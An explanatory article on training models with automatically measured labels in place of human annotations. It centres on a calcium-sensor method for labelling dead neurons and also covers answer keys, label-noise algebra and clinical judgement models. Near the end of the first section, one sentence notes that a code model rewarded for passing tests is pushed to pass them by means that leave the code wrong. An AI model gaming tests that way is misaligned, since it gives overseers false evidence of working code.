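# Training models on automatically measured labels instead of human annotations

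## What a measured label is and how it differs from a human annotation

In supervised learning, a program called a model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with an answer, called a label. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. In many well-known datasets, the labels are annotations, meaning that a person looked at each input and wrote down what it showed. A measured label comes instead from an instrument, a laboratory test or a record of what happened afterwards, so nobody has to judge the input.

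Biologists who study diseases like Parkinson's photograph neurons in a dish over several days and need to know which ones have died. A trained person can judge this from the shape of the cell. *Superhuman cell death detection with biomarker-optimized neural networks* (Linsley, Linsley and colleagues, 2021) instead used neurons with a fluorescent sensor, which glows more strongly in red once the calcium inside the cell reaches a level that live cells do not show. A program labels each picture "live" or "dead" by comparing the glow with a threshold, so no person has to judge the cell. The model receives only a green image of the cell's shape, without the red signal.

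### Input, target, measured label, human judgement

The example contains four things. The input is the green picture. The target is the fact we want to know, which here is whether the neuron has died. The measured label is what the program computed from the red signal. The human judgement is what a trained person would say after looking at the same green picture. The target and the label are easy to confuse because they nearly always agree in a good experiment, but the label is a number from a device rather than the fact about the cell itself. The same four categories apply to medical images.

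| Case | Input | Target | Measured label | Human judgement from the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a dish | Green picture of its shape | Has the cell died? | Calcium signal above or below a threshold | A trained curator's view of the shape |
| Screening mammogram | X-ray of the breast | Does the woman have cancer? | Biopsy result, or later follow-up without a cancer | A radiologist's suspicion score |
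| Chest X-ray | The X-ray | Does the patient have Covid pneumonia? | Laboratory test for the virus | A radiologist's reading |

In each row, the measurement uses information that the model will not have when people use it. The red signal is available only during the collection of training data, because later users will photograph cells without a sensor. During training, the model takes a green picture and outputs a score for "dead". The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring that score closer to the label from the red signal. Over tens of thousands of pictures, any feature of shape that tends to accompany a strong red signal comes to have more influence on the score, whether or not a biologist has ever described it. The model learns to estimate from shape alone what the sensor would have read.

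The model can do this only to the extent that the shape carries the information. If two neurons look identical in green and only one is dead, no model will classify both correctly. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach from a given input is called the best achievable accuracy, or Bayes accuracy. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, state a common working assumption that human error in problems of perception is roughly the lowest possible error, and also roughly the error of the best model anyone could train. This seems sensible for cats and handwritten digits, but there is no particular reason to believe it for dying neurons. A measured label makes it possible to check the assumption, because the label does not depend on what people can see.

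### Where the labels come from

Sources of labels differ in how much human judgement they involve. A direct sensor reading involves little, as does an automated check, such as a program that runs code against tests and records a pass or fail. People still designed the sensor, drew the line between live and dead, and wrote the tests, but they made those choices once for all examples rather than judging each one. *Fluorescently labeled nuclear morphology is highly informative of neurotoxicity*, a follow-up to the neuron work, uses the term "quantified label" for a label produced this way and contrasts it with labels from human curation.

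Labels depend more on human judgement when a person produces them by reading a better instrument than the model will have. A pathologist has to interpret a biopsy under a microscope, and pathologists sometimes disagree. But they interpret the tissue, while the model receives only the mammogram, so their interpretation does not bring into the label whatever radiologists habitually overlook in mammograms. Clark and Clark's own experiment has a similar structure. They shrank images of handwritten digits to sizes between 1 × 1 and 28 × 28 pixels, showed them to people, and scored the answers against the label that came with the full-size original. The experiment could count human errors because the labels belonged to the sharp originals rather than the blurred versions people saw.

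Outcomes recorded later involve widely varying amounts of judgement. Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022) gives the example of an X-ray on which a radiologist sees signs of Covid pneumonia. That reading is an educated guess. Without a laboratory test or a record of what happened to the patient, nobody who later trains a model on the image can tell whether the reading was correct. The article describes Nightingale Open Science, a project that offers researchers medical data tied to outcomes. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, applies the same principle to its datasets on heart attack, cancer metastasis and other conditions, in which each image comes with data on what happened to the patient instead of a doctor's interpretation.

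A recorded outcome can still depend on somebody's decision about what counts. Hardt and Recht (2021) give the example of "default on a loan" in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. In one dataset from the US Federal Reserve, whoever defined default chose to count anyone who was at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or who had a new collection account or a public record item.

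One dataset can hold several of these sources. *Open source dataset for the RSNA screening* describes the mammograms used in a 2023 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. Every image has a breast density and a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade their suspicion. Both normally come from reading the mammogram itself, so they are annotations. The images also have pathology results. Most women with an unremarkable mammogram never have a biopsy, so the organisers needed follow-up of the patients over time to confirm that those examinations were truly negative. The same images could therefore train a model to predict what radiologists think, using the BI-RADS scores, or to predict cancer, using the pathology and follow-up results.

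### Splitting the data and scoring the model

A model can score well on examples it has effectively memorised, so practitioners divide their data. They train the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions and settings, and hold back a test set for the final score. Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first such split to Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs, who trained his system on scanned handwritten letters and digits from 40 people and tested it on those from another 10. Dividing by writer was a good decision because, if one person's characters had been in both sets, the test would partly have measured the system's familiarity with that person's handwriting. The same problem arises when images of one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

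Even a clean test set measures a model's accuracy only on data from the same source. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two popular image benchmarks using the original procedure, every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, although models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too.

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right. It is misleading when one class is rare. If one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Many medical papers therefore report the AUC, or "area under the curve". Most models output a score, and the AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of positive cases the model catches against the share of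 negative cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score changes.

Hardt and Recht also advise scepticism toward AUC. They draw curves for two models with the same AUC. When false alarms are limited to at most 10% of the negative cases, one model catches 80% of the positives and the other only 50%.

### What an answer key can show

A benchmark is a shared test set with a fixed answer key, and the meaning of a score depends on who or what wrote the key. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, distinguish how often a model's answer is true from how often it agrees with human annotations. Many benchmarks use agreement as the measure of truth, which assumes that the annotators are right.

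Suppose that annotators sorted 1,000 pictures into live and dead cells and got 900 right, and that their labels then became the key. A model that reproduces their answers, mistakes included, scores 100%. A model that is right about every cell scores 90%, because the key counts it wrong on each of the 100 pictures that the annotators misjudged. The better model ranks lower, and nothing in the scores gives the reason away. Taking the majority view of several annotators removes some careless slips. It does not help where the same misleading feature fools most of them; as Xu and colleagues point out, identical answers from two annotators do not make either of them correct. (They also derive a way to certify some models from annotations alone, at the price of assumptions about how annotators err.)

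If the key comes from a sensor that is always right, the perfect model scores 100% and the annotators score 90%. Real sensors make mistakes. If this one mislabels 2% of cells at random, the perfect model scores 98%. The annotators match the key on 882 of the 900 cells they judged correctly and on 2 of the 100 they misjudged, so they score 88.4%. The model still scores higher, though its lead shrinks from 10 points to 9.6.

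That result depends on the sensor's mistakes being random label error, meaning that once we know whether a cell is live or dead, the mistakes are unrelated to anything else in the picture. Systematic label error follows a pattern in the input. A model trained on the sensor's readings could learn that pattern and be scored as correct for repeating the sensor's mistakes, while people who judged the same pictures would get no such credit. Measured labels therefore make it possible to show that a model is more accurate than people, but that comparison is only as reliable as the measurement.

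The handwriting data that Bledsoe used, one of the oldest benchmarks in the field, seems to have had labels that did not come from readers. Bell Labs had collected the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, so the correct label was presumably the character the writer intended. Readers could therefore be wrong, which made it meaningful to compare their error rate with a machine's. In an informal experiment that Hardt and Recht recount, readers misidentified 15.7% of the characters on average, while a machine from the same research group misidentified 31.7%.

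Later comparisons were often looser. About 49,000 workers from an online job market labelled ImageNet, the photograph collection that drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s, by saying whether each candidate photograph showed the thing in question. In 2015 researchers announced that their model was the first to surpass human-level performance on it. The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who had practised less, had an error rate of 12%. Because errors were counted against the crowd's labels, a rate below 5.1% meant that the model agreed with the crowd more often than the first person did.

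A more thorough study later found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. On the 590 object categories, out of 1,000 in total, the best labeller was wrong less than 1% of the time and still beat every model. Much of the human error came from the benchmark's 118 dog breeds.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examines similar claims about language understanding, recommends that benchmark makers train and pay their annotators better and publish each annotator's answers, so that others can measure the gap between the best and worst annotators. These sensible steps would have exposed the weakness of the 5.1% figure early. They give a fairer estimate of what people can do, but the answer key still consists of human annotations.

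All of this assumes there is a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a neuron is dead. Whether a film review is enthusiastic arguably depends on how readers take it, so a good panel's verdict is about as close to the target as one can get.

The first question about a system trained on measured labels is whether the input contains the signal. Linsley and colleagues suspect that some of their pictures do not show enough to settle whether the neuron is alive. The second is whether the measurement tracks the target. Calcium is a proxy for death, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In support of this proxy, *Genetically encoded cell-death indicators (GEDI) to detect an early irreversible commitment* reports that the sensor's signal correlated with standard markers of neuronal death and often preceded them. Hardt and Recht warn that more data cannot repair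 a poor proxy, because the model only gets better at predicting the flawed quantity. The third question is whether anything acts to influence the measurement. A neuron does nothing to influence its sensor, but a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests is under pressure to pass them by any means, including ones that leave the code wrong.

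## From a sensor reading to a training label: detecting dead neurons

*In Silico Labeling* (Christiansen, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a joint project of Google, Harvard and the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, was a forerunner of the neuron experiment. Biologists usually make the parts of a cell visible with fluorescent dyes or antibodies, which take time to apply and can harm the cell. The researchers suspected that an ordinary microscope picture already contains much of what a dye would reveal. They photographed the same cells under ordinary light and with the dye glowing, keeping the microscope stage still so that the pictures matched pixel for pixel. They then trained a neural network to predict from the ordinary pictures how brightly each pixel would glow, using the measured glow as the label.

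One of the dyes, propidium iodide, mostly stains dead cells. On pictures held back from training, the predicted and real brightness of this dye had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Biologists marked the dead cells in both the predicted and real pictures. The predicted pictures showed 97% of the dead cells, and 98% of the cells that looked dead in them were dead, after the team reclassified some apparent errors as cell debris.

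Even with cultures stained with a marker for neurons, four biologists in the same project disagreed about 10% of the time on whether an object was a neuron. When one biologist annotated both the real stain and the predicted one, the annotations differed in 11 to 15% of cases, which Christiansen and colleagues considered comparable to the inconsistency between biologists. *Exceeding the limit for microscopic image translation* (2024) reports more accurate predicted images of neurons and axons than the 2018 network's on two public datasets. A 2026 review, *‘In silico labelling’*, describes how researchers now combine the technique with generative models and with polarised light.

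Dyes are less suitable for following neurons over several days because they can be toxic and tend to stain a cell only after it has visibly decayed. Steven Finkbeiner, whose Gladstone laboratory took part in the 2018 work, therefore worked with colleagues to design a sensor that neurons produce themselves.

### How calcium marks a dead neuron

A living neuron keeps the calcium in its interior fluid well below the level outside the cell. The level rises briefly whenever the neuron fires, so an ordinary calcium sensor lights up in a healthy, active cell as well as in a dying one. *Genetically encoded cell-death indicators (GEDI) to detect an early irreversible commitment* describes a sensor that avoids this problem. The researchers took a sensor designed for a compartment inside the cell where calcium is always high, and removed the part of the protein that holds it there. The modified sensor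 floated in the interior fluid, where the brief rises from firing are too small to set it off.

In a test, three seconds of electrical stimulation lit up an ordinary calcium sensor but not the new one, while sodium azide, a poison, lit up both. When the researchers removed calcium from the surrounding liquid, the poison no longer produced the glow, so most of the calcium must have come from outside the cells.

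The strength of the red glow also depends on how much of the sensor gene a neuron has taken up. To correct for this, the gene also encodes a second protein, which glows green in both living and dead cells. The cell makes the two proteins in equal amounts, and a program divides red by green to get the GEDI ("genetically encoded death indicator") ratio. The green protein spreads throughout the cell, so it also provides the picture of the neuron's shape.

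Green brightness therefore affects both the model's input and its label. The researchers found that the ratios for live and dead neurons are closer together in cells that make little of the two proteins. Dim cells are thus probably mislabelled more often, and dimness is visible in the picture. This could introduce some systematic label error, though it is hard to tell how much from the published results.

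Oza, Williams and Blackburn (2026), in *A live cell biosensor protocol for high-resolution screening of therapy-resistant cancer cells*, set out the formula for the threshold between live and dead, which they took from the original sensor work:

threshold = average live ratio + 0.25 × (average dead ratio − average live ratio)

One rat neuron had a ratio of 0.018 on four successive readings and 0.170 on the fifth. If those were the two averages, the threshold would be 0.056. For the first calibration, the researchers measured neurons before and five minutes after a dose of sodium azide, so they knew which ones were dead without judging their shape. But for neurons used to model Parkinson's, Huntington's and other diseases, they calculated the threshold from a subset of cells that people had classified by eye. That threshold therefore depended on some human annotation, even though nobody annotated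 the individual cells it was later applied to.

The researchers also checked the sensor against what later happened to the neurons. In one comparison, people classified a few neurons as live although their ratio was above the threshold, and by the next picture all of them had broken up or stopped glowing. The team then followed 94,106 neurons and found that 0.28% crossed the threshold and later fell back below it. They traced these cases to software that had outlined the cell badly or confused it with another object.

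Those checks mainly rule out live cells that the sensor marks as dead. The sensor can also miss deaths. In zebrafish larvae, the red sensor's ratio did not rise in neurons that showed clear signs of degeneration. The researchers suspected that the fluid around the neurons contained too little calcium, and a variant of the sensor that binds calcium more tightly did respond.

### Making the training set

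Linsley and colleagues began with rat neurons that a robotic microscope had photographed over several days. In each picture, a program identified the cell bodies as bright objects within a certain range of sizes and cropped a square around the centre of each one. It then calculated the ratio and labelled the green picture "live" or "dead".

Most ratios fell into two clusters. The team discarded cells that lay between the clusters or far above them, explaining that such values typically came from badly outlined cells. This left 53,638 live and 22,533 dead neurons, all from the first round of photographs. (The paper's methods section gives a total of 96,171 images, which does not match.)

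The team used VGG16, a standard image network already trained to classify everyday photographs. They left its early layers, which detect simple visual patterns, almost unchanged and trained the later ones from random starting values. Because dead neurons were rarer than live ones, they weighted the two classes to compensate. They also flipped and rotated the images so that the network could not learn to rely on a neuron's orientation.

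On held-out pictures from the first round, the network's labels matched the sensor's 96.8% of the time, with an AUC of 0.96. Labeling every neuron "live" would be right about 70% of the time on a set with the same mix of live and dead neurons as the training data. The team then tested the network on 478,987 neurons from later rounds, where it was 96.4% accurate with an AUC of 0.92. Accuracy ranged from 88.4% to 97.4% across 20 batches.

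These later pictures came from the same series of experiments as the training pictures, and some may show the same neurons at a later age. Bledsoe avoided this kind of overlap with his handwriting data. The results show that the method works on one laboratory's data, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on data from other laboratories.

### The comparison with four curators

To compare the network with people, the team used 3,000 pictures that were not in the training set, in batches with equal numbers of live and dead neurons. Four trained curators looked at the same green pictures one at a time and pressed a key for "live" or "dead". The network matched the sensor 90.3% of the time, and the curators matched it between 79% and 86% of the time. The network was also about a hundred times faster. It was less accurate here than in the earlier tests, probably because half of these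 neurons were dead and it was somewhat worse at recognising dead ones.

The team also took the most common answer among groups of curators, up to all four, and the groups were still less accurate than the network. The remaining gap must therefore come from mistakes the curators tended to share, rather than from careless slips.

The pictures on which they disagreed suggest what mistakes the curators made. When the curators classified a dead neuron as live, the picture typically showed neurites, the long fibres that extend from the cell body, and the curators seem to have relied too heavily on them. When they classified a live neuron as dead, the picture was often slightly out of focus, or it showed debris nearby or a rounded cell body. The network also missed some dead neurons that the curators recognised.

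On more than 9% of the pictures, both the network and the curators' consensus were wrong. The network was wrong on 9.7% overall, so the consensus was also wrong on nearly all the pictures the network got wrong. Asking the curators to check the network's answers could have corrected fewer than 1% of the pictures, even if everyone had known which answers to change.

Because of these shared errors, Linsley and colleagues suspect that some pictures do not show whether the neuron is dead. This is plausible, because the sensor often responds before a neuron's shape changes, and two other network designs reached similar accuracy. If so, the best achievable accuracy on this set might not be much above 90%. But the same pattern would appear if the sensor had mislabelled some neurons, because the network and the curators would both be marked wrong for correct answers. The badly outlined cells found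 elsewhere make this a real possibility for at least some of the pictures. A better network, or the same one with more data, might also find signs that all three designs missed.

### What the network used

The team used GradCAM to map which parts of each picture most influenced the network's decision. GradCAM calculates how strongly the network's score for "dead" (or "live") depends on the features detected in each part of a picture. The maps highlighted the outline of the central neuron and its neurites rather than the background. In cells with additional fluorescent markers, the highlighted areas overlapped with the outer membrane and, to a lesser extent, the nucleus.

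A map of this kind shows where the influential features are but does not prove that the answer depends on them, so the team replaced one region at a time with visual noise and recorded how often the network's answer changed. They did this for 4,619 neurons the network had classified as dead and 5,122 it had classified as live.

Erasing the neurites or the outer part of the cell body was most likely to change "live" to "dead". Erasing the inner part of the cell body, where the nucleus lies, often changed "dead" to "live" but rarely changed "live" to "dead". The inner and outer parts of the cell body were the smallest areas erased, so the size of the missing area cannot explain the result.

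The team then repeated the test on neurons that the network had classified correctly but at least two curators had got wrong. For almost all the dead neurons in this group, the network needed the inner region to get the answer right. This is the best evidence in the paper that the network's advantage came from a particular cue that people had missed.

Nobody had previously described green fluorescence in the region of the nucleus as a sign of death. The cue is unclear, because the green protein is present both inside and outside the nucleus and so would not obviously reveal a rupture of the nuclear membrane. The erasing test fills part of the image with noise, and a neuron with a patch of noise in it is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the changed answers may be a reaction to the patch itself. Erasing areas without cells had less effect, which is reassuring, but noise in a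 bright nucleus may disturb the network more than noise in an empty corner.

### Pictures of the nucleus alone

*Fluorescently labeled nuclear morphology is highly informative of neurotoxicity* (2022) tested whether the nucleus contains enough information. The researchers killed many of the mouse neurons they studied with glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to communicate but that is toxic in excess. This time the calcium sensor was green, and a red protein provided the picture. The red protein spread through the whole cell in one group of neurons, while in the other an attached signal directed it to the nucleus.

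They again left out the ambiguous cells. In the whole-cell group, a neuron counted as live if its ratio was below 0.1 and as dead if it was above 0.25. In the nuclear group, the cut-offs were 0.03 and 0.055. Each group had 6,778 pictures, with 5,422 for training and 678 each for validation and testing.

The 2021 network worked well on the red pictures of whole cells but did no better than chance on the pictures of nuclei. New networks trained on each type of picture had similar accuracy, and both beat the curators (five for whole cells, three for nuclei) on seven batches of 50 pictures. The networks therefore did not need the tens of thousands of training examples used in 2021.

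The nuclear pictures changed in unexpected ways when a neuron died. The red protein leaked out of the nucleus into the rest of the cell, so the glowing area grew, whereas in whole-cell pictures it shrank. Many dead neurons also had a small, dense spot visible only at low image contrast. This spot coincided with the condensed DNA found in dying cells. On dead neurons, the importance maps typically highlighted either the spot or broken neurites.

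The researchers speculate that the 2021 network used the same spot. They acknowledge that its failure on the nuclear pictures counts against this idea, although the different size of the glowing area could also explain the failure. The original cue therefore has no settled explanation, although its location is known. The spot also suggests that display settings can put people at a disadvantage, because a curator cannot see a detail that the screen's contrast hides, while the network receives every pixel's brightness as a number.

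### Where the advantage disappeared

The 2021 network had already shown a milder version of this problem. Linsley and colleagues tested it on three sets of mouse neurons, photographed with similar but not identical settings. It was more accurate than some curators on some sets, but it did not consistently outperform all the curators. The change of species and small differences in imaging removed the lead it had on rat neurons.

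They also tested the network on HEK293 cells, a human cell line grown from kidney tissue, which have no neurites and look quite unlike neurons. The network was 83.3% accurate, so at least some of the signs it had learned must apply to other types of cell. However, the team had killed these cells with sodium azide and detergent and photographed them 20 minutes later. Such sudden deaths may be easier to recognise than the gradual ones seen in disease.

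The network did worst on human motor neurons grown from stem cells. Some came from patients with ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons, so they are closer to what researchers want to study. The network's overall accuracy was 86.1%, but it correctly classified 91.2% of the live neurons and only 41.4% of the dead ones. These figures imply that about 90% of the neurons were alive, so labelling every neuron "live" would have been more accurate. The AUC was 0.68. On batches with equal numbers of live and dead neurons, the network averaged about 70% accuracy, which was not significantly different from the curators' accuracy.

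A possible explanation, according to Linsley and colleagues, is that these motor neurons often pulled in their neurites long before the calcium sensor responded, a delay the team had not seen in mouse neurons from the cortex. For much of that time, a neuron would have looked as if it were dying while its label was still "live". People did equally badly, so pictures of this type of cell may contain less information about calcium. The team recommends retraining the network on a small set of sensor-labelled pictures whenever the microscope or experiment changes, and continuing to check its answers against the sensor.

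Even so, the network was useful for comparing groups of neurons. Biologists often want to know the hazard ratio, the risk of death in one group relative to another at any given time. For neurons with one ALS mutation, the hazard ratio relative to healthy neurons was 1.52 using the network's classifications and 1.35 using the sensor. Neurons with a second mutation unexpectedly survived longer than healthy ones, with hazard ratios of 0.79 using the network and 0.83 using the sensor.

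A classifier that misses many deaths can still rank groups correctly if it misses them at similar rates in each group. Those rates would differ if a mutation changed how neurons look when they die. The curators' classifications showed the same trends as the network's, so the network's main benefit here was speed.

### Two weaknesses in the evidence

Both neuron studies left ambiguous cells out of the training data. This was reasonable, because many of those cells had unreliable labels that would have taught the network the wrong answer. But it also made the data easier to classify. Suppose a network is 96% accurate on clear cases, and one cell in ten is ambiguous. If it does no better than guessing on the ambiguous ones, its accuracy on all cells is 91.4%. Anyone who uses the network in an experiment will have to classify those cells too, or find a way to recognise them without the sensor.

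Linsley and colleagues report that their network also classified the discarded cells well. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because any score needs labels to compare with, and the team had discarded these cells because it did not trust their ratios. Leaving out ambiguous cells does not obviously favour the network over people, since clear cases would be easier for both. It mostly affects how far the accuracy figures apply to a real experiment.

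The other weakness is that the curators had been trained to recognise dead neurons by shape, without the sensor's labels. The network had learned from more than 76,000 neurons labelled by the same sensor that later scored the test. The network's lead of 4 to 11 percentage points may therefore reflect both an ability to detect signs that people cannot see and a closer match to the sensor's criterion for death. A fairer comparison would have shown the curators a few hundred pictures with the sensor's labels before testing them, which might have corrected their reliance on neurites.

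*celldeath* (La Greca, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) took a similar approach with different cells. The team gave some cultures camptothecin, a drug that kills cells, and gave others only the liquid used to dissolve it. Each culture's label was the treatment it had received. Five experienced researchers tried to classify 50 pictures taken an hour after treatment, then studied 500 labelled examples and tried another 50. They were right 48.8% of the time before studying the examples and 46.4% afterwards, no better than guessing. A network averaged 96.6% on a separate experiment that was kept entirely out of the training data.

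This makes it less likely that a short period of feedback would have closed the gap on neurons, but the two tasks differ in important ways. The neuron curators were already well above chance, so they had useful cues whose weight they could have adjusted. And 500 examples are few compared with what a network receives. (Pointing out a specific cue to people might work better than leaving them to find it.)

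A network trained on the treatment label learns to detect exposure to the drug, which is not quite the same as death. La Greca and colleagues confirmed with laboratory tests that the drug started to kill the cells, but mostly after the first hour. The network could also have relied on any other consistent difference between the treated and untreated cultures. Linsley and colleagues suggest treatments as one possible source of automatic labels for other experiments. Such labels are easy to obtain, but they measure the target less directly than a sensor inside each cell does.

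### Later uses of the sensor

*Small Extracellular Vesicles From Radioresistant H3K27M‐Pediatric Diffuse Midline Glioma Cells* (2025) later used the sensor to study whether tiny packets released by cells of a childhood brain tumour help other tumour cells survive radiation. Two standard laboratory tests for cell survival were misleading because the packets produced a signal even when no cells were present, so the researchers switched to the sensor, which tracks each cell separately.

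Oza and colleagues published a general protocol for this kind of work in February 2026, using cells from the same type of tumour. They wanted to find individual cells that survive radiation or drugs, which a test of the whole population would miss. After a moderate dose of radiation, the number of cells above the threshold rose steadily over 36 hours. A common test for caspases, enzymes that become active in one form of cell death, showed a significant increase only at 36 hours.

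The labels also depend heavily on the threshold. For radiation, Oza and colleagues compared cells before a very high dose with cells 24 hours after it and applied the formula above, which gave 1.02. For a drug called JQ1, they instead used the highest average ratio that the cells reached after a lethal dose, which was 1.06. They conclude that researchers need to recalibrate the threshold for each treatment. This is sensible, but they set the two thresholds by different rules, so the difference may not reflect the treatments at all. Setting the threshold at the average also puts many of the calibration cells below it, including some that may have been dead.

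Other markers of death have sometimes been too unreliable to provide labels. *Automated detection of apoptotic bodies and cells* (2023) aimed to train networks to recognise the fragments that dying cells shed. The researchers had a stain, annexin V, that is meant to mark dying cells, but they found it unreliable in their recordings. They instead labelled 7,884 pictures by hand, with help from trained biologists.

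## Why the model can overtake the annotators

People can fall short of the best achievable accuracy because they miss a cue, as the neuron curators apparently missed whatever the network found near the nucleus. They can also give a known cue the wrong weight, as the curators seem to have done with neurites. And they are inconsistent, so the same person may judge the same case differently on different days.

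The inconsistency can be large even among specialists. Eye doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs on a five-point scale. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) found that two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A doctor who graded the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time.

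Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow an approach from survey research and psychological testing and treat a label as a sum:

label = truth + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + passing error

An annotator has a stable tendency if, for lack of medical knowledge, they reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it. Accepting "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" in one session and rejecting it in the next is a passing error. The difficulty term covers mistakes that all annotators tend to make on a given item.

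Averaging many labels reduces the annotators' passing errors, and also their tendencies if those point in different directions. A model trained on annotations does much of this averaging automatically, because its training data contains thousands of similar pictures labeled by different people on different days, and it has to give one score to pictures it can't distinguish. Inconsistency can therefore be corrected without measured labels.

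Neither averaging nor a majority vote helps with a cue that no annotator knows or that all of them overrate. Training on measured labels can fix both problems because it weights each cue by how well it predicts the measurement. Measured labels also help when every annotator fails on a picture, either because they all missed a sign or because the picture contains none. The difficulty term combines these two cases, and we can't separate them using the annotations alone. If a model trained on measurements does better than chance on such pictures, at least some of them contain a sign that the annotators missed.

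### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Psychologists noticed the benefit of consistency long before neural networks were common. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the test scores, to reproduce that clinician's judgements as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians themselves.

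This technique became known as judgemental bootstrapping. A weighted sum always gives the same answer for the same scores, so it applies a clinician's general policy without the lapses. A formula fitted to the recorded diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46. In this case, consistency improved accuracy slightly, and using recorded diagnoses instead of the clinicians' opinions improved it much more.

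Robyn Dawes, who had found a similar advantage for models of judges in graduate admissions, later showed that the clinicians' weights hardly mattered. In his 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he reported that random weights with the correct signs gave an average correlation of 0.30 on Goldberg's data. Equal weights gave 0.34, better than the models of the clinicians. Bootstrapping is therefore good evidence that people apply their knowledge inconsistently, but weaker evidence that a model extracts subtle expertise from their answers.

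Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict behaviour better than clinicians do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) traces this result to how comparisons between the two are scored. A statistical rule wins almost by definition when there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and only average accuracy counts. The neuron comparison met all of these conditions. Biologists could not touch the dish or look at the cell again an hour later, which might have helped them do better.

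### Why random errors preserve the ranking

Measurements also contain errors, so a model trained on them can overtake the annotators only if it can be more accurate than its own labels. For two classes, a few lines of algebra show when this is possible.

Suppose the label misses a share *a* of the true positives and marks a share *b* of the true negatives as positive, and that both rates are the same whatever the input looks like. A picture *x* can then receive a positive label in two ways. Either the target is present and the label does not miss it, or the target is absent and the label is a false alarm:

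P(label = 1 given x) = (1 − a) × P(target = 1 given x) + b × P(target = 0 given x)

The two target probabilities add up to 1, so we can replace the second with 1 minus the first and collect terms:

P(label = 1 given x) = b + (1 − a − b) × P(target = 1 given x)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves this as a step towards its main results. The formula describes a straight line. If *a* + *b* is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so a picture that is more likely to show the target is also more likely to have a positive label. A model that correctly estimates the chance of a positive label will therefore rank pictures in the same order as a model trained on perfect labels. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the line is flat and the labels carry no information about the target. If *a* + *b* is above 1, the line slopes downwards and the order is reversed.

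The argument therefore holds only for random label error. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), machine learning researchers call this kind of error class-conditional noise, while statisticians and epidemiologists call it nondifferential mismeasurement. The error rates for the two classes may still differ.

### The cut-off has to move

To be right as often as possible, a model should call a case positive when the chance of the target is above one half. Putting one half into the formula gives a matching cut-off of (1 − a + b)/2 for the chance of a positive label, which is still one half if the two error rates are equal.

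Suppose instead that a sensor misses 40% of dead neurons and marks 5% of live ones as dead. The right cut-off is 0.325. A model that used the usual cut-off of 0.5 would call a neuron dead only if the true chance of death was above about 82%. If the sensor missed 60% of dead neurons, the chance of a "dead" label would never rise above 0.4, and the model would classify every neuron as live. Its ranking would still be correct, so its AUC would not fall.

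Natarajan and colleagues correct for wrong labels during training by weighting errors on the two labels differently. With a sensor that misses 40% of deaths, an error on a neuron labelled "dead" would have a weight of 0.675, and an error on one labelled "live" would have a weight of 0.325. The weight for "live" is lower because many of the neurons labelled "live" are in fact dead.

Someone still has to know the error rates, or at least the cut-off. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this a bottleneck, since most existing corrections needed the rates. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) showed that the rates can be estimated from the noisy labels themselves. Under the formula, a picture that certainly does not show the target has a chance of exactly *b* of getting a positive label, and no other picture has a lower chance. The lowest value a well-trained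 model predicts is therefore an estimate of *b*, and by the same reasoning the highest is an estimate of 1 − *a*. This only works if the data contain some clear-cut cases of each class.

*Ground(less) Truth* describes another method, which estimates the error rates of several proxies for the same target from how they agree and disagree. This also requires assumptions about how the proxies relate to the target. A laboratory with a sensor can more simply check a sample of its labels against a slower and better test.

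### How much extra data random errors cost

The slope of the line, 1 − a − b, indicates how much of the signal survives. Natarajan and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a model trained on noisy labels can be than the best model of its type. One part of this limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b), and for simple models it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Keeping that part as small as it would be with correct labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − a − b)² times as much data. This is about twice as much when 15% of the labels in each class are wrong, and 25 times as much when 40% are.

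Guan and colleagues suggest a different estimate, based on the mutual information between label and truth, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after randomly changing 80% of the labels to wrong digits. They calculated that 60,000 of these labels were equivalent to about 1,148 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. For two equally common classes, the same calculation makes one correct label equivalent to about 2.6 labels when 15% are wrong and about 34 when 40% are wrong. The two methods roughly agree, and both suggest that moderate random error is acceptable when an instrument can label another ten thousand cases cheaply.

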